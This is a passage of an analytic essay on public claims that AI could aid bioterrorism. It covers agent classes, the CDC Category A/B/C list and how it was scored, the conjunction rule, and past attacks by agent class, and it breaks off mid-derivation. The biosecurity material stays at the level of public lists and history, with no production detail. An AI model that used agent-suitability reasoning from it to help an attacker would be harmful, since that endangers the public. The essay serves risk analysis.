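# Broad categories of biological agents in public claims about AI misuse

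## What naming an agent class changes in a claim about AI misuse

For several years, intelligence officials, AI companies and researchers have warned that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but most of these warnings do not describe the weapon. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, gave a typical one in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists might develop bioweapons or even create new pathogens. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that he said this had not yet happened, and that he worried about "comparatively low sophistication actors" gaining ability from AI if governments set no effective guardrails. CNA's *AI could 'change the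 stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) put the vaguest part of the speech in its headline. A month earlier, an essay in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, predicted that terrorists "will likely be able to create pathogens" in a way that earlier militants could not.

The claim that AI could help terrorists make bioweapons is true whether a chatbot helps someone poison one person with a toxin or start a pandemic. These events differ greatly in both death toll and likelihood. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, killed five people, while smallpox, brought by European colonists, killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. The biosecurity researcher Steph Batalis told the magazine that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen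 biological attacks of any kind in history, and experts doubted that even the best virologists could yet build a lethal, highly contagious pathogen to order. Another researcher, David Manheim, said that "Biorisk is not one thing." Someone who hears only the general claim can easily combine the likelihood of the small event with the death toll of the large one, and infer a risk that nobody has argued for.

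Naming a class of agent is a cheap way to narrow the claim.

### Terms and classes

A biological agent is a microbe, virus or toxin that someone could use to cause harm. A pathogen is a microbe or virus that causes disease. A toxin is a poison that a living thing produces. It cannot multiply, so the harm it does depends on how much reaches people. An agent class is a broad group of biological agents that a speaker can name without naming any pathogen.

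Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Measuring it requires a baseline, and companies choose different ones. Some compare the model with whatever tools are available today, others with the online resources of a fixed year. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the choice matters because, as general tools improve, each new model can look like a small step over the last even while absolute ability climbs.

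A novice is a person with basic scientific training but no specialist experience. Other writers say "non-expert" or "low-skilled actor", and some include people with no scientific background.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company says stronger safeguards are needed. The Frontier Model Forum found that, as of May 2025, its members' thresholds were mostly variations on one criterion, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Nobody has settled what "significantly" means, and the criterion doesn't include an agent class. Several companies add one to their own thresholds, usually by separating known threats from novel ones.

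Public claims draw on three groupings.

| Grouping | Class | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By spread | Transmissible | The agent spreads from person to person well enough to sustain an outbreak. |
| | Weakly transmissible | The agent spreads between people, but too poorly to sustain an outbreak. |
| | Non-transmissible | The agent harms only those directly exposed to it, as anthrax and toxins do. |
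| By origin | Known | The agent already exists and scientists have described it, whether or not anyone ever used it as a weapon. |
| | Enhanced | Someone has deliberately changed a known agent so that it is more dangerous. |
| | Novel | The agent has no close natural or historical counterpart. |
| By official priority | Category A | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives the agent first priority in preparing for bioterrorism. |
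| | Category B | The CDC gives the agent second priority. |
| | Category C | The CDC gives the agent third priority. |

Agents that share one class can differ in another. Smallpox and anthrax are both known agents and both in Category A, but only smallpox spreads from person to person. Everyday wording does not always fit the classes. In the Reuters summary, McCallum's "new pathogens" could mean only novel agents or enhanced ones as well.

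### Likelihood, severity and checkability

Naming an agent class in a claim can separately affect how probable the stated event is, how many people it could harm, and what evidence would count for or against it.

When a claim names a different agent class, the likelihood and severity of the event often change in opposite directions. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says the most immediate misuse risk is that AI lowers barriers for inexperienced people. It considers AI-assisted pathogen design the risk with the worst consequences, but places it in the long term. A speaker who switches from "bioweapons" to "new pathogens" is therefore describing a less likely but worse event. Whether the overall risk is higher or lower depends on which of the two changes more, which can't be determined from the class name alone.

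For severity, the most important distinction is whether an agent is transmissible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, argues that AI-enabled bioweapons are a qualitatively different kind of threat because engineered pathogens can replicate themselves and spread around the world. That is a good reason to worry about transmissible agents, but it does not apply to toxins, which do not replicate, or to anthrax, which does not pass from one victim to the next. Grouping them all as "bioweapons" implies that any of them could kill as many people as a transmissible agent.

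In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues compared the worst cases from two controversies over published research, both involving agents that would count as bioweapons. They judged that the worst case for a newly reported botulinum toxin was "more a new weapon of terror than a global catastrophe", because even state weapons programmes had struggled to cause mass casualties with highly lethal toxins. For an enhanced form of smallpox that could evade the vaccine, they judged the worst case to be a threat to civilisation.

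Naming an agent class also affects whether a claim can be checked, which is the effect readers most easily overlook. The bare claim that AI "could help" is almost impossible to refute, because any failed experiment is compatible with success by another person, model or agent. Some official language claims even less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that major developers released some models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That may be a sound reason for caution, but it describes missing evidence, and an outsider cannot refute it with a single result.

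A claim that names a class of agent can be checked against particular results. Transformer describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. This result is much stronger evidence about viruses than about toxins. The magazine also reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted five biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with a language model from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. The trial is evidence against the claim that models of that time helped novices much in handling known agents. It doesn't show what an expert could do towards making a novel agent, or how much the stronger models that companies have released since would help.

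Asking which class a piece of evidence belongs to also exposes mismatches that a general heading such as "AI and bioweapons" can hide. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites several studies to show that AI-enabled biological risk is real, including one in which a drug-discovery model proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules within six hours. Those molecules are chemicals, which do not replicate or spread, so the study does not support the accompanying argument about global spread.

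A testable claim specifies the attacker, the baseline for measuring the model's help, and the time period, as well as the agent class. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) specifies most of these: individuals or very small groups, viruses able to cause an epidemic, and a probability per year. This limits the paper's scope. Righetti calls it one narrow pathway and says that anthrax and misuse by states need separate analysis. But readers can dispute each of his numbers, which is hard to do with the "rather vague and imprecise predictions" that one critic he quotes found in much of the terrorism literature.

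### The conjunction rule

One fact about likelihood holds for every class. Adding a detail to a claim can never make it more probable. Probability theorists call this the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described it as perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability. For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

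because P(B given A) is at most 1.

If it rains on 30 out of 100 days like tomorrow, and the rain starts before noon on 12 of those 30, then "it will rain tomorrow" has a 30% probability and "it will rain tomorrow, starting before noon" has a 12% probability. The second forecast is less likely to come true, but it is more useful to someone planning a morning outdoors, and anyone can check it by noon.

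The claim that a terrorist will use a transmissible biological agent made with AI's help can't be more probable than the claim that a terrorist will use any biological agent made with AI's help. How much less probable it is depends on how much the named class excludes. "Known" probably excludes little, at least for attacks by novices, while "novel" excludes nearly all past biological attacks.

The rule only compares a claim with a narrower version of itself, so it can't be used to judge whether an attack with a transmissible agent is more likely than one with a non-transmissible agent. Neither event contains the other, and ranking them takes evidence. If an intelligence chief names a class of agent, listeners may reasonably suspect that he has seen something and raise their estimates. But they should then raise their estimate for the broad claim too, and it must still be at least as high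 as the one for the narrow claim. Unlike "and", "or" can't make a claim less probable. "Bioweapons or even new pathogens" is at least as probable as "bioweapons", and if a new pathogen in a terrorist's hands is a bioweapon anyway, the extra words change the death toll the listener has in mind but not the probability.

People, including experts, routinely break the rule. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The estimate for the more detailed event was more than three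 times as high, which is impossible if both groups held the same beliefs. Each person saw only one version, so the contrast between the two could not have led anyone to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

They explained that a plausible cause makes an outcome easier to believe, and that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. This is a hazard for claims about AI misuse. "If someone released a novel transmissible agent, millions could die" may be quite probable as a conditional statement. People can easily carry that confidence over to the claim that someone will build and release such an agent, which is much less likely. Naming a class of agent makes a claim more vivid as well as more precise, and the vividness pushes the listener's estimate too high.

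The same experiments found two ways to reduce this error. On a question about men, 65% of students rated being over 55 and having had a heart attack as more common than having had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when the question used counts out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. For a claim about AI misuse, the equivalent is to estimate the broad event first, then estimate how many cases out of 100 would involve the named class.

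### Why writers stop at the class

Writers on this subject usually don't name the pathogen and the method, even if that detail would make a claim easier to test. Lewis and colleagues give the general reason. Information is highly hazardous when it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available, and the hardest missing pieces of a puzzle are the most dangerous to supply. An attacker learns nothing practical from agent classes, because the CDC publishes its categories and "transmissible" and "novel" are ordinary words. But a discussion of why a particular pathogen would suit a particular attacker might supply a missing piece, even if every fact in it were public.

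General talk also carries some risk. Lewis and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that the international ban on biological weapons between the world wars drew Japan's attention to their usefulness, and that American alarm about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. The danger came from the attention itself, which a warning about "bioweapons" attracts as much as one about "transmissible agents". These cases therefore bear on whether to speak publicly at all, and give little reason to avoid naming a class.

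When a claim names only the class of agent, outsiders can check less of it. Scientists normally find errors through openness, and *Biosecurity in an age of open science* predicts that more openness will improve defences against biological threats for most biological research, but may raise the risk of misuse for a small subset. The botulinum case, which falls in that subset, shows how even well-meant secrecy can make an overstated danger harder to correct. In 2013 the researchers who reported the new toxin withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that existing antitoxins did not work against it. Lewis and colleagues recount that when other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, both on how different the toxin was and on whether the antitoxins worked.

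The same difficulty affects claims about AI, and sometimes the people making them. Anthropic said in a safety report on one of its models, quoted by Transformer, that it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because of restrictions on access to information. An outsider who reads that a model gives novices little help with known agents can ask whether the test involved novices, whether it concerned known agents, and what the baseline was. But the outsider mostly has to rely on people with access to judge whether the test tasks were the ones that matter for a real weapon.

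## The CDC's Category A, B and C list

People who warn about "a Category A agent" are using a term from emergency planning. In 1999 the US Congress began an effort to improve the country's response to bioterrorism, and the CDC became the lead agency for public health planning. Many microbes can make people ill, but far fewer could overwhelm health services on a large scale, so the CDC first had to decide which ones to prepare for. Its three categories rank agents by how urgently the health system needed to prepare for them, which is related to how dangerous they are but not the same.

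### How the CDC made the list

*Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents* (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002) describes how the list was made. On 3 and 4 June 1999, academic infectious disease specialists met with public health officials, law enforcement officials, and civilian and military intelligence experts. They reviewed five unclassified lists of biological threats, including the military's list of warfare agents and the list of select agents, whose possession and transfer US law regulates. Those with security clearance also reviewed intelligence about suspected threats. The group could not simply adopt the military's priorities, because civilians vary much more in age and health than soldiers do.

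The participants judged agents on four criteria:

- public health impact, meaning illness and death
- the potential to reach large populations, both at first release and through later spread between people
- public perception, meaning fear and possible civil disruption
- special preparedness needs, such as stockpiles, surveillance and diagnostic tests

The experts made these judgements subjectively at the meeting. CDC staff afterwards looked for measurable indicators of each criterion, but they scored only the agents the experts had already picked, not everything that can infect people.

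The scales appear in the paper's appendix, *Risk-Matrix Analysis Process Used to Evaluate Potential Biological Threat Agents* (2002). For deaths, an agent scored +++ if at least half of untreated people would be expected to die, ++ for 21% to 49%, and + for 20% or less. For preparedness, it scored one + for each kind of special preparation it would require: stockpiling treatments, stepping up surveillance and education, and improving rapid laboratory tests. To measure public perception, the staff counted headlines about each agent in a database of about 233 newspapers and 70 radio and television sources for the year to 1 June 1999. They gave +++ to any agent with more than 45 headlines and 0 to any with fewer than five.

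Rotz and colleagues illustrate the scoring by comparing smallpox with brucellosis, a bacterial disease. Smallpox scored higher for deaths because it kills about 30% of untreated patients, while brucellosis kills at most 2%. Smallpox also scored higher for spread, because it passes from person to person, and for preparedness, because the country needed more vaccine. The CDC put smallpox in Category A and brucellosis in Category B.

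The staff assigned each category after "an overall evaluation" of the scores. The paper gives no formula, but adding up the plus signs reproduces the same division, with Category A entries totaling 10 to 14 and Category B entries 5 to 9.

The CDC's *Biological and Chemical Terrorism*, a strategic plan published in April 2000, contained all three lists, but the paper explaining the scores did not appear until February 2002.

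### What each category means

Category A has six entries: smallpox, anthrax, plague, botulism, tularemia, and a group of viral hemorrhagic fevers that includes Ebola and Lassa. Rotz and colleagues describe these as the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties. Most require broad preparation, including better surveillance and laboratory diagnosis, and stockpiles of specific medicines. The agents also either have a moderate to high potential for large-scale dissemination or are notorious enough to cause mass fear.

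Category B agents generally cause less illness and death than Category A agents and are less well known to the public. They require some improvement in medical awareness, surveillance or diagnosis, but little stockpiling beyond what Category A requires. Category B includes several threats to food and water.

Category C is for agents that the experts did not then consider a high bioterrorism risk but that could become one. None of them gets a dedicated programme. General work on detecting unexplained illness and tracking emerging diseases is supposed to cover them.

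Most readers will have seen a shorter version of the category definitions. An archived 2009 copy of the CDC's *Bioterrorism Agents/Diseases* web page defines Category A agents as a risk to national security because they spread easily or pass between people, kill at high rates, might cause panic, and require special preparation. It defines Category B agents as moderately easy to spread, with moderate rates of illness and low mortality. These definitions don't fully match the underlying scores. Glanders and ricin are both in Category B, but glanders received the top score for deaths and ricin the middle one, so neither fits "low mortality".

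### Category A does not mean contagious

The published ratings cover sixteen diseases and toxins, six in Category A and ten in Category B. Four of the six scored columns are enough to show what a reader can and can't learn from the category label.

| Disease or toxin | Category | Deaths if untreated | Person-to-person spread | Public perception | Special preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
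| Smallpox | A | ++ | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| Anthrax | A | +++ | 0 | +++ | +++ |
| Plague | A | +++ | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Botulism | A | +++ | 0 | ++ | +++ |
| Tularemia | A | ++ | 0 | + | +++ |
| Viral hemorrhagic fevers | A | +++ | + | +++ | ++ |
| Viral encephalitis | B | + | 0 | ++ | ++ |
| Q fever | B | + | 0 | + | ++ |
| Brucellosis | B | + | 0 | + | ++ |
| Glanders | B | +++ | 0 | 0 | ++ |
| Melioidosis | B | + | 0 | 0 | ++ |
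| Psittacosis | B | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| Ricin toxin | B | ++ | 0 | 0 | ++ |
| Typhus | B | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| Cholera | B | + | +/- | +++ | + |
| Shigellosis | B | + | + | + | + |

Anthrax, botulism and tularemia, half of the Category A entries, score zero for person-to-person spread, meaning low or no risk of transmission. They are in Category A because of how many people they could kill after a single release, how much the public fears them and how much public health preparation they require.

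The other three entries differ greatly. The appendix gives + to agents that spread mainly by contact, ++ to those that spread mainly through the respiratory route, and +++ to those that do both. Only smallpox scores +++. (One sentence in the appendix ends the scale at ++, but the table gives smallpox +++, so the staff must have used the longer version.) The scale therefore records how an agent spreads, not how fast or how easily. Viral hemorrhagic fevers and shigellosis, a gut infection, both score +, but this does not mean that they pose the same epidemic risk.

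Five of the sixteen entries (31%) score above zero if cholera's ambiguous "+/-" counts. The share is 50% in Category A and 20% in Category B. Two of the six Category A entries score ++ or more, and none of the ten Category B entries do. So "Category B" is fairly good evidence that an agent does not spread well between people, while "Category A" does not settle whether it does. These percentages shouldn't be read as frequencies in nature, because they come from a short table that planners made for their own purposes, in which one row can cover several viruses.

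The label is much more informative about lethality. Every Category A entry scored at least ++ for deaths, compared with two of the ten in Category B.

The misreading probably comes from the "or" in the CDC's definition, which covers agents that "can be easily disseminated or transmitted from person to person". Anthrax qualifies only because it is easily disseminated, and summaries can easily omit that condition. The Center for Food Security and Public Health's *The CDC Category Listing of Potential Bioterrorism Agents* (2004), a fact sheet from Iowa State University, shortens the criterion to "Easily transmitted from person-to-person". A reader who relied on it would believe that anthrax and botulism are contagious.

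### Likelihood, engineered agents and public fear

The experts had no information on whether terrorists were more likely to use one agent than another, so likelihood of use played no part in the ranking. Rotz and colleagues say this twice. What they ranked was the chance that an agent, if someone used it, would have an overwhelming effect on public health. In symbols,

P(overwhelming harm from an agent) = P(use) × P(overwhelming harm given use),

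and the categories address only the last term. Suppose that a Category A agent is ten times as likely as a Category B agent to cause overwhelming harm once someone uses it. If terrorists are twenty times less likely to use it, it still contributes half as much to the total risk. The paper itself says that small attacks may be more likely than large ones because they are less complex to carry out, and that health agencies must prepare for the large ones anyway. That is a sound way to plan a stockpile, but it gives no support to a forecast.

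Some officials have still read the list as a forecast. Northern Nevada Public Health, a local health authority, tells residents that Category A covers the agents "considered to be the most likely" to be used in a bioterrorist act. The agency made a good-faith mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's experiments would lead one to expect, confusing a conditional probability with an overall one.

The federal government later tried to estimate likelihood. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) reports that the Department of Homeland Security sent its first bioterrorism risk assessment to the White House in January 2006, as a first attempt to apply probabilistic methods to the problem. The assessment was secret, so the public can't look up which agents the government thought most likely, and the categories are no substitute for it.

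The 1999 experts also discussed genetically engineered agents but left them out because they could not predict what such agents would be like, and so could not say what preparation each would need. This makes sense for a list meant to direct spending on particular vaccines and tests. It also means that every agent in Category A is a known one. As the CDC uses the term, a claim that AI could help make "a Category A agent" does not cover enhanced or novel agents. OpenAI has nonetheless attached the label to a threshold for novel threats, which the 1999 experts did not rate.

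Public fear and stockpile needs did count, and in some cases they decided an agent's category. Tularemia and ricin have the same scores for illness, death, dissemination and person-to-person spread. Tularemia is in Category A and ricin in Category B because tularemia scored one more plus each for public perception and preparedness. Botulism and glanders also match on the first four criteria, and the other two again put them in different categories. Fear alone was not enough to put an agent in Category A, since cholera had the highest possible score for public perception and still went into Category B.

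This part of the ranking looks especially dated because its headline count reflects what American newspapers and broadcasters covered in the year to June 1999, more than two years before the anthrax letters. Cholera's high score may reflect reports of ordinary outbreaks more than worry about terrorism. The preparedness scores were also bound to change as preparations progressed. Rotz and colleagues expected smallpox to lose points once the country had enough vaccine and better tests, even though the virus itself would not have changed.

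### What "could be engineered" means in Category C

Although the experts set engineered agents aside, the CDC's web page defines Category C as including emerging pathogens that "could be engineered for mass dissemination in the future" because they are available, easy to produce and spread, and potentially very harmful. Rotz and colleagues don't mention engineering in their definition, which describes agents that might become threats as scientific understanding of them improves.

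The word on the web page was already in the CDC strategic plan of April 2000, so there have been two official descriptions of Category C almost from the start. In the first, it is a watch list for natural diseases that scientists do not yet understand well, while in the second it sounds like a forecast of what weapon makers might do.

The members of the category fit the first description better. The 2000 plan's list includes Nipah virus, hantaviruses, yellow fever and drug-resistant tuberculosis, and the 2009 web page names only Nipah and hantavirus as examples. All of these occur in nature. A version altered to be more dangerous would be an enhanced agent, and neither document rates enhanced agents. The word "engineered" is also ambiguous, because elsewhere the plan uses it to mean preparing an agent for release, which need not involve changing its genes.

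The plan says that terrorists might use new agents, or organisms that are not on its list, including genetically engineered ones. Those agents belong to no category, so it would be a mistake to use Category C as an official label for AI-designed pathogens.

### Select agents and the NIAID list

Two other American lists share many of the same names and are easy to confuse with the CDC's categories.

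The select agent list has legal force. According to the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012), the test for the human-health part of the list is whether an agent has the potential to pose "a severe threat to public health and safety". A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must register with the government, and its staff must pass background checks. The categories impose no such duties. The select agent list is also broader, because it covers threats to crops and livestock as well as people. It is older too, since an early version was among the documents considered in June 1999.

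The select agent list includes a group called Tier 1, which is under the tightest legal controls. Luiggi, in *Newly blacklisted pathogens*, reported that the government first put 11 pathogens there, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola, and required closer checks on the people who handle them. Tier 1 overlaps heavily with Category A, but the two lists rank agents differently. In January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024), three species of *Brucella* came off the select agent list altogether and Nipah virus moved up into Tier 1, even though the CDC's planning list gives *Brucella* a higher priority (Category B) than Nipah (Category C).

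The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds much of America's research on infection, kept its own Category A, B and C list. In an older version, NIAID used almost the same definitions as the CDC but listed many more agents, and said it had made the list to manage its research programmes. The two lists sometimes disagree. The CDC gives hantavirus as an example of Category C, while NIAID placed the hantaviruses that cause a severe lung disease in Category A. "Category A" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which list they mean.

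As of 2026, some of these lists are much better maintained than others. The government still maintains the select agent list because the law requires officials to review and republish it every two years (Federal Register, 2024). The Federal Select Agent Program expected more rule changes after those of January 2025.

NIAID also still maintains a list, but no longer uses the letters. NIAID's *Emerging Infectious Diseases Pathogens* now presents a single set of "research areas of interest", sorted into bacteria, viruses, toxins and so on. The institute reviews the list periodically and added several viruses in the 2024 fiscal year. *NIH Institute Told To Drop 'Biodefense' and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (Edwards, 2026) reported in February 2026 that managers had told NIAID staff to remove both terms from its site. It is unclear whether that instruction had anything to do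 with the removal of the letters.

There is little sign that anyone maintains the CDC's categories, which rest on judgements made in 1999. In 2002 Rotz and colleagues said that the categories were not definitive and that evaluation would continue, but no later round of scores has become a standard reference as theirs did. The CDC's *General Fact Sheets on Specific Bioterrorism Agents*, last reviewed in April 2018, still referred readers to the agency's page on bioterrorism agents. Since then the scheme has appeared mostly in other organisations' documents. The Minnesota Department of Health was still presenting the three categories in October 2022, including the line about engineering. ASPR TRACIE's *Bioterrorism and High Consequence Biological Threats* (April 2026), a federal reading list for emergency planners, uses the phrase "category A agents", though only to describe an article from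 2015.

### Criticism of threat lists

*Microbial threat lists* (Casadevall and Relman, 2010) is the most thorough published criticism, and it mainly addresses the select agent list. Casadevall and Relman, both microbiologists, argued that such lists appear to define a problem while narrowing how people think about it. They said these faults apply to all lists of this type, and named NIAID's Category A, B and C list as an example.

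One of their objections is that a list of microbes ignores the people the microbes infect. Smallpox is a frightening weapon today because countries stopped vaccinating against it after its eradication. It would not have seemed much of a weapon when nearly everyone was immune. An agent's danger depends on the population it meets, which changes over time while the list stays the same. Rotz and colleagues wrote that successful eradication might bring new agents onto the list as immunity faded, but that foresight only helps if someone revises the list.

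Casadevall and Relman also pointed out that one name on a list can cover strains of very different virulence, and that every microbe has some potential as a weapon, so the line between listed and unlisted microbes is less sharp than it looks. Both criticisms apply to the categories too. A further complaint, that the rules discourage research on vaccines and treatments, applies only to the select agent list, because Category A status does not restrict laboratory work and, if anything, should attract funding for that research.

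In *Study by Center for Health Security identifies characteristics of microorganisms* (2018), scholars at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security criticized preparedness more broadly. They said that the field relied mostly on a historical list based on biological warfare agents, political considerations and recent outbreaks, and so failed to account for the most serious agents that are still unknown or have no precedent. They proposed looking instead at the traits that would let a microbe cause a global pandemic. Their description fits the CDC's categories well, since participants in the 1999 meeting started from older lists and excluded what they could not predict. The criticism seems a little harsh on the original decision, because nobody can stockpile a drug for an unknown disease, but it is much stronger against people who treat the list as a guide to the worst that could happen.

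### What "a Category A agent" adds to a claim

By the conjunction rule, the claim that AI could help a terrorist make a Category A agent can't be more probable than the claim that it could help one make "a bioweapon". The narrower claim leaves out everything in Categories B and C, everything unlisted, and everything engineered. The list can't be used to work out how much less probable the narrower claim is, because its makers had no data on likelihood. Past attacks don't settle the question either, since the 2001 letters carried anthrax, a Category A agent, and the 1984 Oregon salad bar contamination involved *Salmonella*, which the CDC puts in Category B. An audience that takes "Category A" to mean "most likely", as the Nevada health authority did, will wrongly judge the narrower claim to be more probable.

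The Category A label gives some indication of severity. An agent with that label would probably kill more than a fifth of the people it made ill if they went untreated. But the death toll depends at least as much on how many people fall ill, which the label doesn't indicate. The six entries include botulinum toxin, which doesn't spread from person to person, and smallpox, a virus that spread around the world for centuries. The label also doesn't indicate the size of an attack, which was small in the case of the anthrax letters.

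A claim about "a Category A agent" is true if AI helps with even the least difficult of the six entries, so it is at least as probable as the same claim about any single entry. Readers, however, usually think of smallpox. The term "bioweapons" is misleading in the same way, on a larger scale. Adding the word "transmissible" before "Category A agent" would remove most of the problem.

The list's biggest advantage is that it makes claims easier to check. It is short, public and more than twenty years old, so nobody can quietly redefine it after a test has gone badly. If a company reports that its model gave no significant help with Category A agents, an outsider can ask how many of the six entries the tests covered, since a good result on one would not show the same for the other five. The outsider can also ask whether any of the tested agents spread from person to person. The company could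 answer both questions without naming a pathogen.

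## Past biological attacks sorted by agent class

Few groups or individuals outside government have seriously attempted a biological attack, and three cases dominate the public record. All three involved known agents that could not sustain an outbreak by spreading from person to person.

### Oregon, Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

In September 1984, members of the Rajneeshees, a religious cult based in rural Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars with *Salmonella*, which causes food poisoning. Carus reports in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998) that they wanted to make residents too ill to vote in a local election. Epidemiologists who investigated the outbreak counted 751 infected people, of whom about 45 went to hospital and none died (*A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination*, 1997). *Salmonella* is weakly transmissible. Infected restaurant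 workers may have spread some of the illness by accidentally contaminating food, but the outbreak ended within about a month. Only a later criminal investigation established that the original contamination was deliberate.

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult that wanted to kill large numbers of people, repeatedly tried to attack targets in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s with botulinum toxin and anthrax, both of which are non-transmissible. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls the cult's programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and put a man with doctoral training in virology in charge of the biological work. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which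 killed 13 people, does not count as a biological attack because it used sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

The anthrax letters of 2001 reached journalists and members of Congress within weeks of the September 11 attacks. They killed five people and made another 17 ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, was solely responsible. The EU Non-Proliferation eLearning course *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* treats this as unproven. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a leading specialist with access to secure laboratories, so the case is poor evidence of what a novice could do.

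| Case | Agent | Spread between people | CDC category | Ill, including those who died | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oregon, 1984 | *Salmonella* | Weakly transmissible | B | 751 | 0 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, early 1990s | Botulinum toxin | Non-transmissible | A | None known | 0 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, early 1990s | Anthrax | Non-transmissible | A | None known | 0 |
| US letters, 2001 | Anthrax | Non-transmissible | A | 22 | 5 |

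The Category B agent made about 34 times as many people ill as the anthrax letters did, and killed none of them.

### Enhanced agents, novel agents and epidemics

The smaller cases don't add any new classes. Carus researched 269 allegations of illicit use of or interest in biological agents in the twentieth century. Of these, 54 concerned terrorists, and he could substantiate 27 of the 54. Terrorist groups apparently acquired an agent in only eight cases, and five groups used one or tried to. The five were the two cults, the Mau Mau, the Polish resistance in the Second World War, and Dark Harvest. The British blamed the Mau Mau for poisoning livestock in Kenya with a plant toxin. A Polish official claimed that the resistance had killed 200 Germans with biological agents, but nobody has confirmed it. Dark Harvest left anthrax-contaminated soil outside a British weapons research site as a protest.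 As of the end of 2000, the Oregon attack was the only biological attack by any of the five groups that Carus could say had harmed people.

The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), at the University of Maryland, keeps a more recent record. Its main database covers ideologically motivated use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by non-state actors from 1990 to June 2024. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 284 attacks or attempted attacks, 28 of them involving a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has used a toxin, which can't start an epidemic.

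*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts 123 biological events, including plots as well as attacks, in an earlier version of the same database that ended in 2020. The toxin ricin accounted for 51 of them, anthrax for 18 and botulinum toxin for 13. These three agents clearly don't spread between people, and together they account for 82 events, or 90% of the 91 in which the database identifies an agent. The main exception is HIV, which appears three times. It spreads between people and has caused a natural pandemic, but the paper doesn't report whether any of those three events infected anyone.

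Death counts are small and vary with what each researcher includes. Tin and colleagues attribute 19 deaths to biological agents between 1990 and 2020. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, in which only the anthrax letters killed anyone.

None of these sources records a non-state attack that used an enhanced or novel agent, or one that started a sustained epidemic. The absence of enhanced and novel agents is inferred from the agents the sources name, and the agent is unknown in 32 of the events that Tin and colleagues counted. Aum Shinrikyo came closest to using an enhanced agent. Members said the cult had planned to genetically engineer its anthrax to be more lethal, but there is no evidence that it succeeded, and Bleek thinks the task was almost certainly beyond its abilities.

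The record probably omits some failed attempts, because Binder's team used only public sources and Carus found that nearly all bioterrorists try to hide their use of an agent. A sustained epidemic would be much harder to miss, though people might mistake a deliberate one for a natural one, as the Rajneeshees hoped.

The count of zero also applies only to non-state actors. According to *Yersinia pestis, Biological Warfare, and Bioterrorism*, Japan and the Soviet Union both weaponized the plague bacterium, while the United States decided against it. One form of plague passes from person to person, and Carus describes the risk of epidemic spread as serious. The Soviet Union also worked on enhanced agents. After its collapse, the United States gave former weapons scientists research grants on condition that they did not sell weapons materials, especially genetically engineered pathogens. EU Non-Proliferation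 eLearning estimates that at least 30,000 people worked for Biopreparat, the network of institutes and factories at the centre of the Soviet programme, and finds little evidence that its weapons or knowledge reached anyone else. The record therefore supports the claim that no terrorist is known to have successfully used a transmissible or enhanced agent, but not the broader claim that nobody has ever made a weapon from one.

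### The rule of three

An event that has never happened can still be fairly likely, especially if there have been few opportunities for it. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has happened in none of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/*n*.

The derivation is short. If each attack has the same probability *p* of producing some outcome, the probability that *n* attacks in a row fail to produce it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

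(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

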